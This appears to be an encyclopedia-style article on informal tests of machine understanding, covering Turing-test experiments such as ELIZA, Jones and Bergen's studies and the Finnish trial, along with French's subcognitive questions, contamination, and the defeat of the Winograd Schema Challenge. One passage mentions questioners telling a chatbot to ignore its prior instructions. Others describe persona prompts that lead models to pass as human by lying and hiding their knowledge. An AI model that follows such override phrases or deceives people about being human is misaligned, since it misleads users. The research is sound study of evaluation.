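# Informal tests of machine understanding, and how they change as AI improves

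## What an informal test of understanding is

An informal test of machine understanding, or folk test, is a short question or task that people use, outside any fixed scientific procedure, to judge whether a machine understands. For example, someone asks a program to explain a joke, count the letters in a word or advise on an everyday errand, and decides from the answer whether the program has any understanding. The practice dates back at least to 1950, when Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether they could pass for human in written conversation. It became much easier after late 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT and anyone could try such questions at home. The tests change as machines improve, partly because of the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it.

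In 2023 the computer scientist Lance Fortnow tried a question of this kind on ChatGPT. It had translated a text about the mathematician Vera T. Sós into English with female pronouns, and he asked it why. ChatGPT replied that Vera is a woman's name and that the text was about her life and accomplishments. Fortnow, who was interested in algorithms that can explain themselves, remarked that we can only speculate about why Google Translate picks male pronouns, but we can ask ChatGPT. He was treating a single answer as evidence that a program could account for its own behavior. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport 2026) retells the exchange. Rapaport had asked Fortnow at the time how anyone could know that this was an explanation and not just more statistically likely text. Fortnow admitted to some circular reasoning, but thought that ChatGPT did seem "to be making a good effort at it".

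People draw equally large conclusions from failures. FRUMP, a late-1970s program that summarized newspaper stories, once received a story that began "The death of the Pope shook the world." *Turing Test, Etc* (Seibel, 1992) reports that FRUMP's summary was that there had been an earthquake in Italy and one person had died. FRUMP was fairly successful for its day, but after that summary it is hard to keep believing that it understood the stories it got right.

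An informal test differs from a benchmark, in which researchers put many tasks of one kind to a system in the same form and report an overall score, usually the percentage of correct answers. MMLU, for example, has some 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from anatomy to law (Ananya, *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*). An informal test has one question, or a handful, and no agreed scoring. The questioner can reword a question, follow it up or drop it. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, count that freedom as a strength of testing by conversation, because the interrogator can notice a weak spot and ask more about it, which a fixed list of questions does not allow.

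The same freedom makes the verdict depend on who is asking. Rapaport contrasts a "credulous" judge, who chats with a system in a friendly way and sees no reason to doubt it, with an "incredulous" one, an expert who probes for particular failings. The two can sincerely reach opposite opinions of the same program. Benchmarks remove most of that variation, but they have other problems. In one experiment that Ananya describes, changing the order of the answer options could alter the scores of 11 language models. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has also warned that a system that beats people on a benchmark named after a general ability does not necessarily beat them at that ability.

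### Why one question can seem to be enough

A single question is a useful test of understanding only if the answer is evidence of many abilities that the question didn't test directly. This idea is old. Descartes held that no machine could reply sensibly to whatever anyone said to it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* adds that only things that think can do this, a premise Descartes would probably have accepted. The philosopher Daniel Dennett named the modern version the quick-probe assumption in *Can Machines Think?*, a 1985 essay republished with a new postscript in 2004. The assumption is that passing a short probe can be evidence of broad competence, because nothing could pass it without having many other abilities as well. To explain why a joke is funny, for instance, a person needs vocabulary, some knowledge of manners and an idea of what the listener was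 expecting, all of which are useful for many other tasks.

Dennett illustrated the logic with a mock test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain French dish of pike dumplings for lunch. A city that can offer all of this on any day will almost certainly have the theaters, shops and libraries that the visitor didn't check, even though dumplings don't make a city great. The inference only holds if the city hasn't prepared for the visit. A small town that knew the list in advance could pass by hiring an orchestra and a cook and borrowing a Rembrandt.

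Much of this may not apply to a single question typed into a chatbot, which is about the weakest possible version of Turing's test. Dennett defended a long, unrestricted conversation with a judge who is trying to catch the machine out. *Turing Tests* (Firschein, 1986), a message to an early AI mailing list, reports that Dennett's essay concluded that the unrestricted test is strong enough if people use it well, and that weakened versions of it are everywhere.

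A test with a single question loses the protection against memorization that a long conversation provides. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible remark at every point in a conversation of up to an hour, with all the replies modeled on those of a fictional Aunt Bertha. The machine would pass the Turing test just by looking up replies. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that such a machine is logically possible but replies that its store would have to grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. If a judge could choose among a thousand remarks at each turn, ten turns would already require 10³⁰ stored replies. Nobody could build that, so in practice a long conversation does rule out pure memorization. A single question requires only one stored reply, so memorization is a realistic objection when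 the test is a famous puzzle.

### What "understands" can mean

People who disagree about the result of an informal test often use "understand" in different senses. In one sense, to understand something is to behave appropriately across many cases that involve it. Shieber compares this to being fluent in Italian. If Pietro has talked for an hour in perfect Italian, it is silly to object that he is only faking fluency, because being fluent just means talking like that. Dennett, in *Turing's Brainchild*, defends a similar attitude as ordinary science, on the grounds that whatever thinking is, it ought to have observable effects.

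In another sense, a system understands a subject if it has an internal model of it, a representation of the things involved and how they affect one another, that it can use to answer questions it hasn't seen before. Someone who knows what a pope is and how people react to a pope's death takes "shook" as a figure of speech. FRUMP evidently lacked such a model. Mitchell used this sense in *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (Quanta Magazine, 2021), where she argued that understanding language requires understanding the world, and that a machine exposed only to text could not gain that understanding.

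The remaining sense is conscious comprehension, the experience of grasping what something means.

A question and its answer directly test whether a system behaves appropriately, though only in one instance. Whether the system has an internal model must be inferred, and the inference can be wrong. In one study that Ananya reports, Nouha Dziri and colleagues had language models of the GPT-4 generation multiply numbers and checked each intermediate step. Some final answers were right even though the steps leading to them were wrong. A question that changes a familiar rule is a better test of an internal model, because a remembered answer won't work. Researchers asked GPT-4 to add 27 and 62, first in ordinary base 10 and then in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. It scored above chance on both kinds of problem but far better in base 10, which suggests something between a table of remembered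 sums and a full understanding of how addition works.

Questions and answers provide almost no evidence of conscious comprehension. The best-known argument for this is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook, which tells him what characters to send out in response to the characters that come in. Chinese speakers find his replies perfectly good, but Searle concludes that following rules for symbols is not understanding. Many of his opponents answer that the man is only one part of the system, and that the room as a whole does understand. They have argued about it for decades, but both sides agree on what replies the room gives, so asking it more questions could not settle the dispute. Rapaport would leave it unsettled, because he thinks what intelligence really is matters less than whether people take a system to be intelligent.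 That may be right about the social consequences, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether the next answer will be correct. For that purpose, the relevant senses of understanding are the behavioral one and the internal model.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model receives text as tokens, chunks that are often parts of words. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) describes how a neural network takes the tokens so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. A separate rule then picks one, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. The system adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. When the choice is random, the same question can get different answers.

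A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps become part of the text it uses to generate the answer.

### How much one answer should count

Diagnostic value measures how much a result should change one's belief. It is the chance of the result if the system has the ability, divided by its chance if the system lacks the ability. A result with a value of 1 is equally likely either way, so it should not change anyone's belief. If a system with the ability would pass with probability 0.9, and a system without it with probability 0.1, a pass has a diagnostic value of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and the questioner should multiply their prior odds by 9. Someone who began at even odds ends at 9 to 1, or 90 percent, while someone who began at 1 to 9 reaches only even odds. This is one reason two sensible people can watch the same test and still disagree.

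A failure also has a diagnostic value, which can be weaker or stronger than that of a pass. Suppose a system with the ability would answer a very demanding question correctly 30 percent of the time, and a system without it 1 percent of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that the system has the ability by 30, while a failure multiplies them by 0.7 / 0.99, or about 0.7, which is hardly a change. Turing thought of the conversation game in roughly this way, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. He took doing well as enough to show thinking, but accepted that an intelligent machine might still do badly.

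For most informal tests, nobody knows the two probabilities. One source of error is the difference between competence, what a system is able to do, and performance, what it does on a given occasion and wording. A person who can add will sometimes add up a restaurant bill wrongly. Small changes of wording have had large effects on the performance of language models. Erik Arakelyan and colleagues gave six models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second. They then reworded the second sentence of each pair the models had judged correctly, without changing its meaning. On sentences from outside the training data, the models changed as many as 58 percent of their decisions. Someone who tried only one wording could have rated the models too high or too low, depending on the wording.

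The remedy is more questions, and Shieber works out how many. Three right answers out of four are weak evidence of what share of all possible questions a system can answer, while 75 out of 100 are strong evidence. Suppose a system has a general capacity if it can answer at least half of all possible questions, and passes the test if it answers more than three quarters of *k* questions drawn at random. The chance that a system without the capacity passes is then less than e^(−k/16). This upper limit is about 1 in 500 for 100 questions, but 0.94 for one question, which is too high to give any assurance. The calculation also assumes that the questions are drawn at random from the whole range, but people who set informal tests choose their questions, often because a machine has got them wrong before.

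Contamination is the presence of a test or its answers in a model's training data. It raises the other probability, the chance of passing without the ability. If a riddle and its solution are on hundreds of web pages, a model may reproduce the solution whether or not it could have worked it out. If that raises the chance of an undeserved pass from 0.1 to 0.9, the diagnostic value falls from 9 to 1. Benchmarks can be contaminated too, and OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included portions of BIG-bench and DROP. Outsiders usually cannot check for contamination, because companies keep much of their training data secret.

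Judging a result also requires a human baseline, the score people get when asked the same question in the same way. In 2021 the best programs scored close to 90 percent on one large set of common-sense puzzles. Quanta Magazine put the human score at about 94 percent, which makes the programs' errors look less damning. Informal tests seldom include a human baseline, and the questioner tends to compare the machine with an imaginary person who never misreads a question.

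Even a good baseline can mislead if the system's abilities are not correlated the way a person's are. A child who cannot count to ten cannot do algebra, so an easy question can screen people for a hard skill. Language models have succeeded at tasks people find hard while failing at tasks people find easy, a pattern often called jaggedness. Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 and other models could generate good text yet frequently failed to answer questions about AI-generated text, which Dziri called "a paradox compared to how humans actually operate". A person who can write a passage can nearly always answer questions about it. For a system with such uneven abilities, performance on easy questions is weak evidence about performance on hard ones, and vice versa.

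## Passing for human in conversation

In the game that Alan Turing described in 1950, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, knows them only as X and Y, and must say which is which. The machine tries to mislead the questioner, and the person tries to help. Turing thought that whether machines can think was "too meaningless" to discuss, and proposed asking instead whether a computer could do well in this game. The questioner may ask about anything. In one of Turing's imagined exchanges, the questioner asks whether "a spring day" would work as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet, and is told that it wouldn't scan.

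Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Many people have since read this as a pass mark, with a machine passing if it fools questioners 30 percent of the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and *Who are you?* (2026) both point out that these figures were part of his prediction, not the test. Researchers now more often use 50 percent, the score a machine would get if questioners couldn't tell it from a person and had to guess.

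### ELIZA and the Loebner Prize

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published ELIZA, a program that played a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what the user typed and filling in ready-made replies. Some users reacted to it as if it were a real therapist. The tendency to attribute human qualities to a simple program is now called the ELIZA effect. Rapaport describes a user who talked to ELIZA while pretending to be Hamlet. Most of the replies were predictable, but near the end the program repeated an earlier remark, which in its new context suggested a fresh idea about the play and impressed the user. The idea came entirely from the user, since ELIZA had no information about *Hamlet*.

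Unlike ELIZA's users, the judges of the Loebner Prize were trying to catch the programs out. In this annual contest, which ran from 1990 to 2020, programs tried to convince a panel that they were human. The best entrant won a small prize each year, but nobody ever won the grand prize, reserved for a program that passed convincingly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, transcripts from the contest's first decade show that fairly crude questions were enough to expose every program. Most entrants only wanted to beat the other programs, which didn't require holding a decent conversation for five minutes.

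Now and then a program did well in a single event. PC Therapist fooled half of its judges in 1991, and Eugene Goostman fooled 33 percent in 2014, which led to claims that it had passed the Turing test. Both trials were very small, so they are weak evidence of how an average questioner would have done.

### Questions that need a human life

The cognitive scientist Robert French thought that a well-prepared questioner could expose any machine that hadn't lived as a human being. The questioner could ask whether freshly baked bread smells nicer than a freshly mowed lawn, rather than something a machine can look up, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. People answer the bread question at once, from experience, and most people in one culture give similar answers. French (2000), in *Peeking behind the screen*, calls such questions subcognitive, because the answers come from a largely unconscious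 network of associations that a person builds over a lifetime. He would also ask how good "Flugly" is as a name for a glamorous film star (awful) or a child's teddy bear (quite good, perhaps because it sounds like "fluffy" and "cuddly"), and how good banana splits are as medicine.

French has the questioner rely on statistics rather than intuition. Before the test, she puts a long list of these questions to a large random sample of the human contestant's population and records the distribution of their ratings. She then asks both contestants the same questions and picks as the human the one whose ratings are statistically closer to the sample's. The questions can also test whether a contestant has a body. One of them asks the contestant to press their palms together, fold down the two middle fingers so that the knuckles touch, and try to separate the other pairs of fingertips one at a time.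 The ring fingers won't separate. Anyone with hands can find this out in a few seconds, but a machine would need a detailed theory of the muscles of the hand.

French concluded that the test was too hard to be useful. He compared it to certifying people as strong if they can lift a 5,000-pound rock. Anyone who lifted it would be strong, but nobody will. His version would also fail intelligent people from other cultures, so failing it would show nothing about intelligence.

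French's argument depends on the claim that nobody could program in the answers to an endless supply of such questions. That claim was reasonable in 2000, but a language model picks up associations from text without anyone entering them, and people have written a great deal about the smell of bread. French also published the answer to his finger puzzle, so a model could have learned it from his article. To work against a language model, a question has to draw on something people know but rarely write down.

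*A one-question Turing test for GPT-3*, an online post, describes an attempt to find such a question for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The writer had received a text from a "wrong number" scammer called Amy and wondered if Amy was a bot. The question was which food you would use to prop a book open, and why. People seldom write about how the physical properties of books and food interact, but anyone can work it out. The writer's partner chose a banana, which is close to perfect because it is heavy enough to hold the pages, too thin to hide much text and too curved to roll away, and its skin keeps the book clean.

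Rosie Campbell of OpenAI then asked GPT-3 the question. One answer was "I would use a banana. It is very brown." Another was ravioli, because it would be hard to turn the page. When Campbell framed the question as part of a chat between friends, the answers included cinnamon, "because it's a spice that makes you think of memories", and mayonnaise, for being white, creamy and thick. When she framed it as a silly question at a party, one answer was a banana, for being long and sturdy, but another was strawberry jam. Bananas came up often, and the reasons given were seldom sensible. One reader suggested that bananas are a standard food in jokes. If so, the choice of food is weak evidence about understanding, and most of the evidence is in the reason.

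The readers disagreed about what the failures meant. One of them added examples of good answers to other questions to the prompt, got "can of food" on the first attempt, and concluded that GPT-3 did understand but often produced nonsense. Another objected that a prompt with worked examples is a different test, since part of the original challenge was to work out what kind of answer the question called for. Both points are fair. GPT-3 had been trained to continue text, and a joke is a plausible continuation of a silly question, so the bad answers showed how it performed under those prompts but were only weak evidence of the limits of its competence. A somewhat later version from OpenAI, given a ready-made question-and-answer prompt, also suggested a can of food, and gave the reason that it is stable and won't move around while you read.

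Nobody collected a proper human baseline, although one reader's three-year-old suggested a bowl of muesli "because it's heavy". Amy did worse than the child. She said she didn't understand, and when the writer asked whether cake would do, she answered, "I think it will put!" A bot or a person with poor English could have written that, so the question didn't establish whether Amy was human, which was what it had been invented to do.

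### The Jones and Bergen experiments

In 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, Daniel Jannai and colleagues turned Turing's test into an online game in which more than 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a language model. *Who are you?* reports that players identified their partner correctly 68 percent of the time overall, but only 60 percent of the time when the partner was a bot. Without a weak program for comparison, the study can't rule out that some of the errors came from players who weren't paying attention.

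Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen included ELIZA as a comparison in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). If questioners can spot ELIZA but not a language model, they are evidently trying, and the model is doing something that ELIZA can't. In their first test, questioners on a public website each chatted with one partner for up to five minutes. GPT-4 passed as human in 6 to 49.7 percent of conversations, depending on its prompt. The best prompt told it to be young, sassy, bad at math and careless about spelling. ELIZA passed in 22 percent and beat every version of GPT-3.5, partly because some questioners thought it was too bad to be a modern AI.

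Volunteers from social media are not a representative sample, and some of the human partners had pretended to be bots for fun. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a controlled version with 500 people, recruited through Prolific, a service that pays participants, and randomly assigned roles. Questioners took GPT-4 for a human in 54 percent of games and real people in 67 percent, so they mistook people for machines about a third of the time. Jones and Bergen expect such mistakes, because the better people think machines are, the more often they will suspect a person of being one.

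Both experiments had only one partner per game, which is easier for the machine than Turing's original design. In that design, the questioner talks to a person and a machine, knowing that exactly one is human, and can compare them directly instead of relying on an idea of how people talk. Other researchers had found that questioners caught older language models more than 90 percent of the time in this three-party form. Jones and Bergen ran it with 126 undergraduates and 158 Prolific workers, released the results in 2025, and published them with a further experiment in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). In each of the 1,023 games they analyzed, the questioner saw two chats side by side for up to five minutes and then chose the human.

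The two main models, GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each played under two prompts. The minimal prompt said that the model was in a Turing test and had to convince the questioner that it was human, and included some recent news and the rules of the game. The persona prompt added a character, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With the persona, questioners chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 percent of games and LLaMa in 56 percent. With the minimal prompt, they chose the models in 36 and 38 percent. GPT-4o, which played only with the minimal prompt, was chosen in 21 percent, slightly less than ELIZA's 23.

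Five minutes may be too short to find a machine's weaknesses, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new participants and chats of exactly fifteen minutes. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place, with the same persona. Questioners judged it to be human in 59 percent of games. LLaMa stayed at 56 percent and ELIZA dropped to 17 percent. The table gives this percentage for each kind of partner.

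| Experiment | Partners and time | Best model, with a persona | ELIZA | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, public website | one, up to 5 minutes | GPT-4: 49.7% | 22% | 66% |
| 2024, controlled | one, 5 minutes | GPT-4: 54% | 22% | 67% |
| 2025, controlled | two, up to 5 minutes | GPT-4.5: 73% | 23% | 27% against GPT-4.5 |
| 2026, controlled | two, 15 minutes | GPT-5: 59% | 17% | 41% against GPT-5 |

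Several models have passed by the 50 percent standard. Thirty percent would be a poor pass mark, because ELIZA, a program from 1966, reached 27 percent among the Prolific workers in the 2025 experiment.

### What the questioners asked

Turing imagined questions about chess, arithmetic and poetry. In the 2025 experiment, questioners asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of games. They made small talk in 61 percent, asking what their partners did for a living or had done that day, and asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences in 50 percent. In 19 percent, they asked whether their partner was human.

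Their reasons were similar. The most common, at 27 percent, was linguistic style, such as a typo or a more "human" choice of words. The second, at 23 percent, was how the conversation went, such as one partner repeatedly avoiding questions. Many people could only say that their choice felt right. Those who chose ELIZA as the human often did so because it didn't fit their picture of an AI, and one doubted that an AI would be so rude.

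Questioners were most often right when they typed nonsense or tried a standard trick for breaking a chatbot's instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had been told before, but they rarely did either. The models may have handled such messages badly, or the people who thought of them may have been better questioners in general. One of the more reliable reasons for judging a partner human was that the partner didn't know something any AI should know. A machine therefore has to hide much of its knowledge to pass, which reverses the logic of Turing's proposal. Because a machine can fail by answering too well, failure is very weak evidence that it lacks intelligence.

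Some strategies seem to have become less useful within a few years. In the 2023 experiment, switching to a language other than English was among the strategies most often associated with a correct verdict. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran a three-party test entirely in Finnish, with ChatGPT 5.2 as the machine (*Cultural Competence in Context*, 2026). They expected people to spot it because models have seen relatively little Finnish and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Of the 36 people who finished, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided.

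Like the researchers, the Finnish questioners expected colloquial Finnish to be a sign of a human, and this misled them. They gave a verdict and a reason after each answer, and in 23 cases the reason was that one partner wrote colloquial Finnish. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times. In earlier games of this kind, where people from one social group tried to pass as members of another, language had been the most reliable way to catch the impostor, but here relying on it was less accurate than guessing. Questioners did somewhat better when they looked for known weaknesses of language models, although with only 24 such cases the advantage could be chance.

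These results also bear on French's argument. In the 2024 experiment, people who asked about human experiences reached the right verdict 75 percent of the time, much as he would have predicted. In 2025, such questions were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that the training data contain so many descriptions of being in love, or of wind on one's face, that models can easily imitate them. In Finland, only 14 verdicts rested on bodily or sensory experience, and half of them were right. The best evidence for French's argument is a Turing test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen cite. The model knew climbing slang and facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

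None of these questioners used French's procedure, which involves surveying a population beforehand and comparing long lists of ratings. A questioner who did might still catch a model that everyone else takes for a person. But if detecting a machine requires a survey and a statistical analysis, the associations French had in mind no longer help people recognize one in ordinary conversation. Knowing about AI hasn't reliably helped either. People who said they knew more about language models were more accurate in the 2023 experiment, but not in any later one.

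### Reactions to the pass

*RogueAI* (2026) notes that models routinely pass for human in casual settings, but that few researchers regard this as evidence of intelligence in any robust sense. The main objections to the Turing test are much older than the models, which counts against the charge that researchers have moved the goalposts. Critics have argued since the 1960s that the test is too easy, because people readily see a mind in a simple program. Others complained that it rewards deception, or that imitating people is the wrong goal for AI, just as resembling a bird is the wrong goal for a plane, which engineers judge by how well it flies.

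A newer objection is that the models passed by using superficial tricks, such as slang and typing errors. Jones and Bergen reply that tricks can't be the whole explanation, because in the three-party game a machine has to seem more human than half of the real people it competes with. But if questioners judge mainly by style, a machine can win that comparison on style. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score, though it gave the model only a character to play and no new ability to reason. With the minimal prompt, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 did significantly better than ELIZA, although both were vastly more capable. The test therefore doesn't measure intelligence, at least in the way people now administer it.

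Bergen drew a related conclusion from the persona effect. He told UC San Diego's news service, in *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so. The Finnish experiment suggests that this limitation was temporary. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt. It proposed the persona of a casual young Finn who forgets details, dodges some questions and avoids lists. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which may have helped the model somewhat.

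Rapaport defends Turing by arguing that the test describes how people come to judge that something is intelligent, and was never supposed to detect an inner quality called intelligence. He compares it to a televised cooking contest, where the winner is the chef whose dish those judges preferred that day and the losers may still be good chefs. In his view, it doesn't matter how a system produces its answers, since we don't inspect people's neurons before calling them intelligent. He also argues that there are many Turing tests, not just one. He thinks language models have passed the ones with credulous judges and failed the ones with incredulous judges, who look for such things as planning, initiative, lasting memory and a concern for truth. Rapaport expected parts of that list to go out of date quickly, and some have, now that models work as agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

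The problem with this defense is that Turing wanted average questioners, and said in 1952 that the jury should not be experts on machines. If the result depends on the judge, and only an expert's verdict is worth much, then a pass with ordinary people is mostly evidence about those people rather than the machine. Rapaport accepts this and thinks it is the real danger. He once read in Google's AI overview that the actor David Alan Grier was also a professor of science and technology policy. He was impressed until he checked and found that it had merged two men with the same name.

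Others accept that models have passed but give the result a narrower meaning. Jones and Bergen now see the test as measuring how humanlike a system seems, and whether it could replace a person in a conversation without anyone noticing. In this sense, GPT-4.5 could beat real people because it matched the questioners' idea of a human better than the humans did. Jones described the test as "a game about lying for the models". Segersven and Henttonen treat it as a test of whether a machine can pass as a member of a particular community, and they think this takes more competence than critics imply when they call it mere mimicry. The result can also depend on the setting. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), which describes a group version with 17 people and 19 models, reports only that participants sometimes mistook the models for humans.

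A few philosophers go further and conclude that language models do think. Turing also predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them. Rapaport believes the general public has begun to talk that way but educated opinion remains divided.

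## Pronoun puzzles as a test of common sense

In his 1972 doctoral thesis, the computer scientist Terry Winograd discussed the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence" and a version with "advocated" in place of "feared". Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen in the first sentence and the demonstrators in the second, usually without noticing the choice.

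Both sentences have the same grammar, so readers can't use grammar to work out who "they" are. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, explain what readers seem to use instead. A council that fears violence has a reason to refuse a permit, but it would rarely refuse one because the demonstrators were afraid. If the demonstrators advocate violence, the council again has a reason to refuse, but advocating violence itself would not give it one. None of this is in the sentences, so readers supply it from what they know about councils and protests. For decades it seemed reasonable to suppose that a program would need the same knowledge.

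### Levesque's challenge

In 2011 Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed using such pairs as a replacement for the Turing test. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, an expanded 2012 version by Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, objects that Turing's game depends on deception, since a machine has to claim a height and parents it doesn't have. The paper also says that free conversation makes it too easy for a program to evade questions. The Loebner Prize transcripts were full of puns, quotations and emotional outbursts, but had few direct answers.

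In the best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase "because it's too big", and the program has to say what is too big. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema. The program sees only one sentence from the pair, chosen at random, and picks one of two answers, so marking the test requires no expert judge and guessing scores 50 percent. Simple rules do no better than guessing. For example, a program that always chose the noun nearest the pronoun would be right about one sentence in each pair and wrong about the other.

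Levesque and his co-authors also wanted schemas to be easy enough that "your Aunt Edna" could answer them at once. They rejected a sentence in which Frank was pleased when Bill said that he was the winner, because Frank might be pleased about his own win or about Bill's.

The remaining rules were meant to stop a program from answering without understanding the sentence. They excluded "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", because pills can't be pregnant. They also excluded "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast". A school bus can go fast, but the word "fast" appears near "racecar" much more often, and a program could learn that association by counting words. The authors replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They called a schema that passed this check "Google-proof".

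Such sentences were hard to write. Ernest Davis of New York University wrote most of the original collection in the summer of 2010, at about three schemas an hour, and the set researchers normally use has only 273 sentences.

### From guessing to 90 percent

The challenge was run as a contest only once, in New York in 2016. A program needed to score 90 percent to win the $25,000 prize, according to *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022). Six programs entered, and the best scored 58 percent. That round used 60 pronoun problems instead of schemas. The problems were of a kind that the organizers collected from published text and had planned to use in a preliminary round. Unlike schemas, they have no twins. On the 273 schema sentences, the top-scoring team's method got 52.8 percent. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield, 2023) reports that the prize offer ended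 in 2018 without a winner.

In 2018 Ali Emami and colleagues reached 57.1 percent with a program that turned each sentence into web searches and looked through the results for evidence for each answer. Kocijan and colleagues call it the first system to beat chance on the full set, though it did so by a small margin. Another group calculated that if ten programs guessed, the best would have more than a one-in-three chance of scoring above 55 percent.

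Trieu Trinh and Quoc Le had scored 63.7 percent that same year, higher than the 57.1 percent. They replaced the pronoun with each noun in turn and used language models to calculate which of the two resulting sentences was more probable. Scores rose quickly as the language models improved.

| Year | System | Correct on the 273 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Web searches and hand-written rules | 57.1% |
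| 2018 | Several small language models combined | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, with no extra training | 70.7% |
| 2019 | BERT, with extra training on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with no extra training | 88.3% |
| | People, in two studies | 92.1% (on 143 sentences) and 96.5% |

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) reported the 90.1 percent in *WinoGrande*. They started with RoBERTa, a language model that had learned from a large amount of text by predicting hidden words. They then fine-tuned it, or trained it further on one task, using more than 40,000 new pronoun puzzles written by paid online workers. These puzzles did not include the 273 test sentences. To answer a question, the system put each of the two nouns in the pronoun's place, scored both versions and chose the one with the higher score. Nobody had given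 it a rule about containers and the things that fit in them, so it had learned whatever it knew about trophies and suitcases from text.

### What the system could exploit

Some puzzles broke their designers' rules. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" has to be repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees, so word association gives the answer away. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found 37 such sentences among the 273. But these can't explain the high score. In *Back to Square One*, Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a similar RoBERTa model that got 89.7 percent of all the sentences right, and 89.5 percent of those left after they removed the ones with obvious associations.

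Elazar and colleagues found more serious problems when they gave a point only if the model got both twins right. Its score fell to 79.4 percent; guessing would score 25 percent. The model failed 20.6 percent of pairs, twice the 10.3 percent of sentences it got wrong, so no pair had two errors. In every failed pair, it had therefore chosen the same noun for both twins, even though the changed word should have reversed the answer.

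They also deleted parts of the sentences. Given only a fragment such as "because it is too large", the model still chose the right noun 65 percent of the time. A person would have to guess, so the fragments must have contained clues that the designers had missed. If the model guessed whenever it had no clue, a score of 65 percent would mean that clues gave away the answers to about 30 percent of the questions. That is a large share for a test that was supposed to have no such clues, but far too small to explain a score of 90 percent.

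It is less clear what produced the rest. Elazar and colleagues tested language models without fine-tuning. They replaced the pronoun with the right noun and asked the models to fill in "large" or "small". When the models had to get both twins right, they did no better than chance. The researchers concluded that most of the apparent common sense came from training on thousands of similar puzzles. GPT-3 scored 88.3 percent without such training, which is evidence against this as a general explanation, although the text it learned from included some of the test questions.

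### The designers' verdict

Davis and Leora Morgenstern helped write both the 2012 proposal and *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Gary Marcus, a well-known skeptic about language models, also co-wrote the later paper. The paper accepts that machines have largely overcome the challenge as originally formulated. It argues that the challenge was easy for people and easy to mark, as its designers had intended, but was not an adequate test of common sense.

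Kocijan and colleagues' main explanation is that they had assumed a machine would have to solve the puzzles the way people seem to. They also think the puzzles covered too little. Hardly any were about what one person believes about another person's beliefs, and none were about ethical choices such as how to share scarce resources. And a system might use the fact that big things don't fit into small containers to interpret a pronoun, yet be unable to use it to plan how to pack a suitcase. They therefore say that success on the trophy sentence is not even "guaranteed to be progress" on the larger problem.

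This is a big retreat from the claims made in 2012. The strongest was that anything that answered a series of these questions correctly was very probably "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people". Levesque and colleagues preferred a weaker version, that it would be behaving in a way we would say shows thinking in people. They considered it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of the words could reverse the answer in the councilmen example. Even after RoBERTa's result, *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) still described the examples as "in principle requiring a deep understanding" of the text. The same five people wrote the *Defeat* paper.

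The 2012 proposal was also inconsistent about methods, so both supporters and critics of RoBERTa could quote it. It says that if statistical approaches work better, "so be it", but also that systems using statistics alone, with no world knowledge or anything like reasoning, would not be "conforming to the spirit of the test".

Critics had raised the main objection before machines beat the challenge. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that it would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Ed Hovy said that year that a smart graduate student could probably work out how to solve it. Vid Kocijan, the lead author of the *Defeat* paper, was a graduate student when he built the BERT system that scored 72.5 percent. The paper says the critics were right, even though 90.1 percent was still a little below the human scores.

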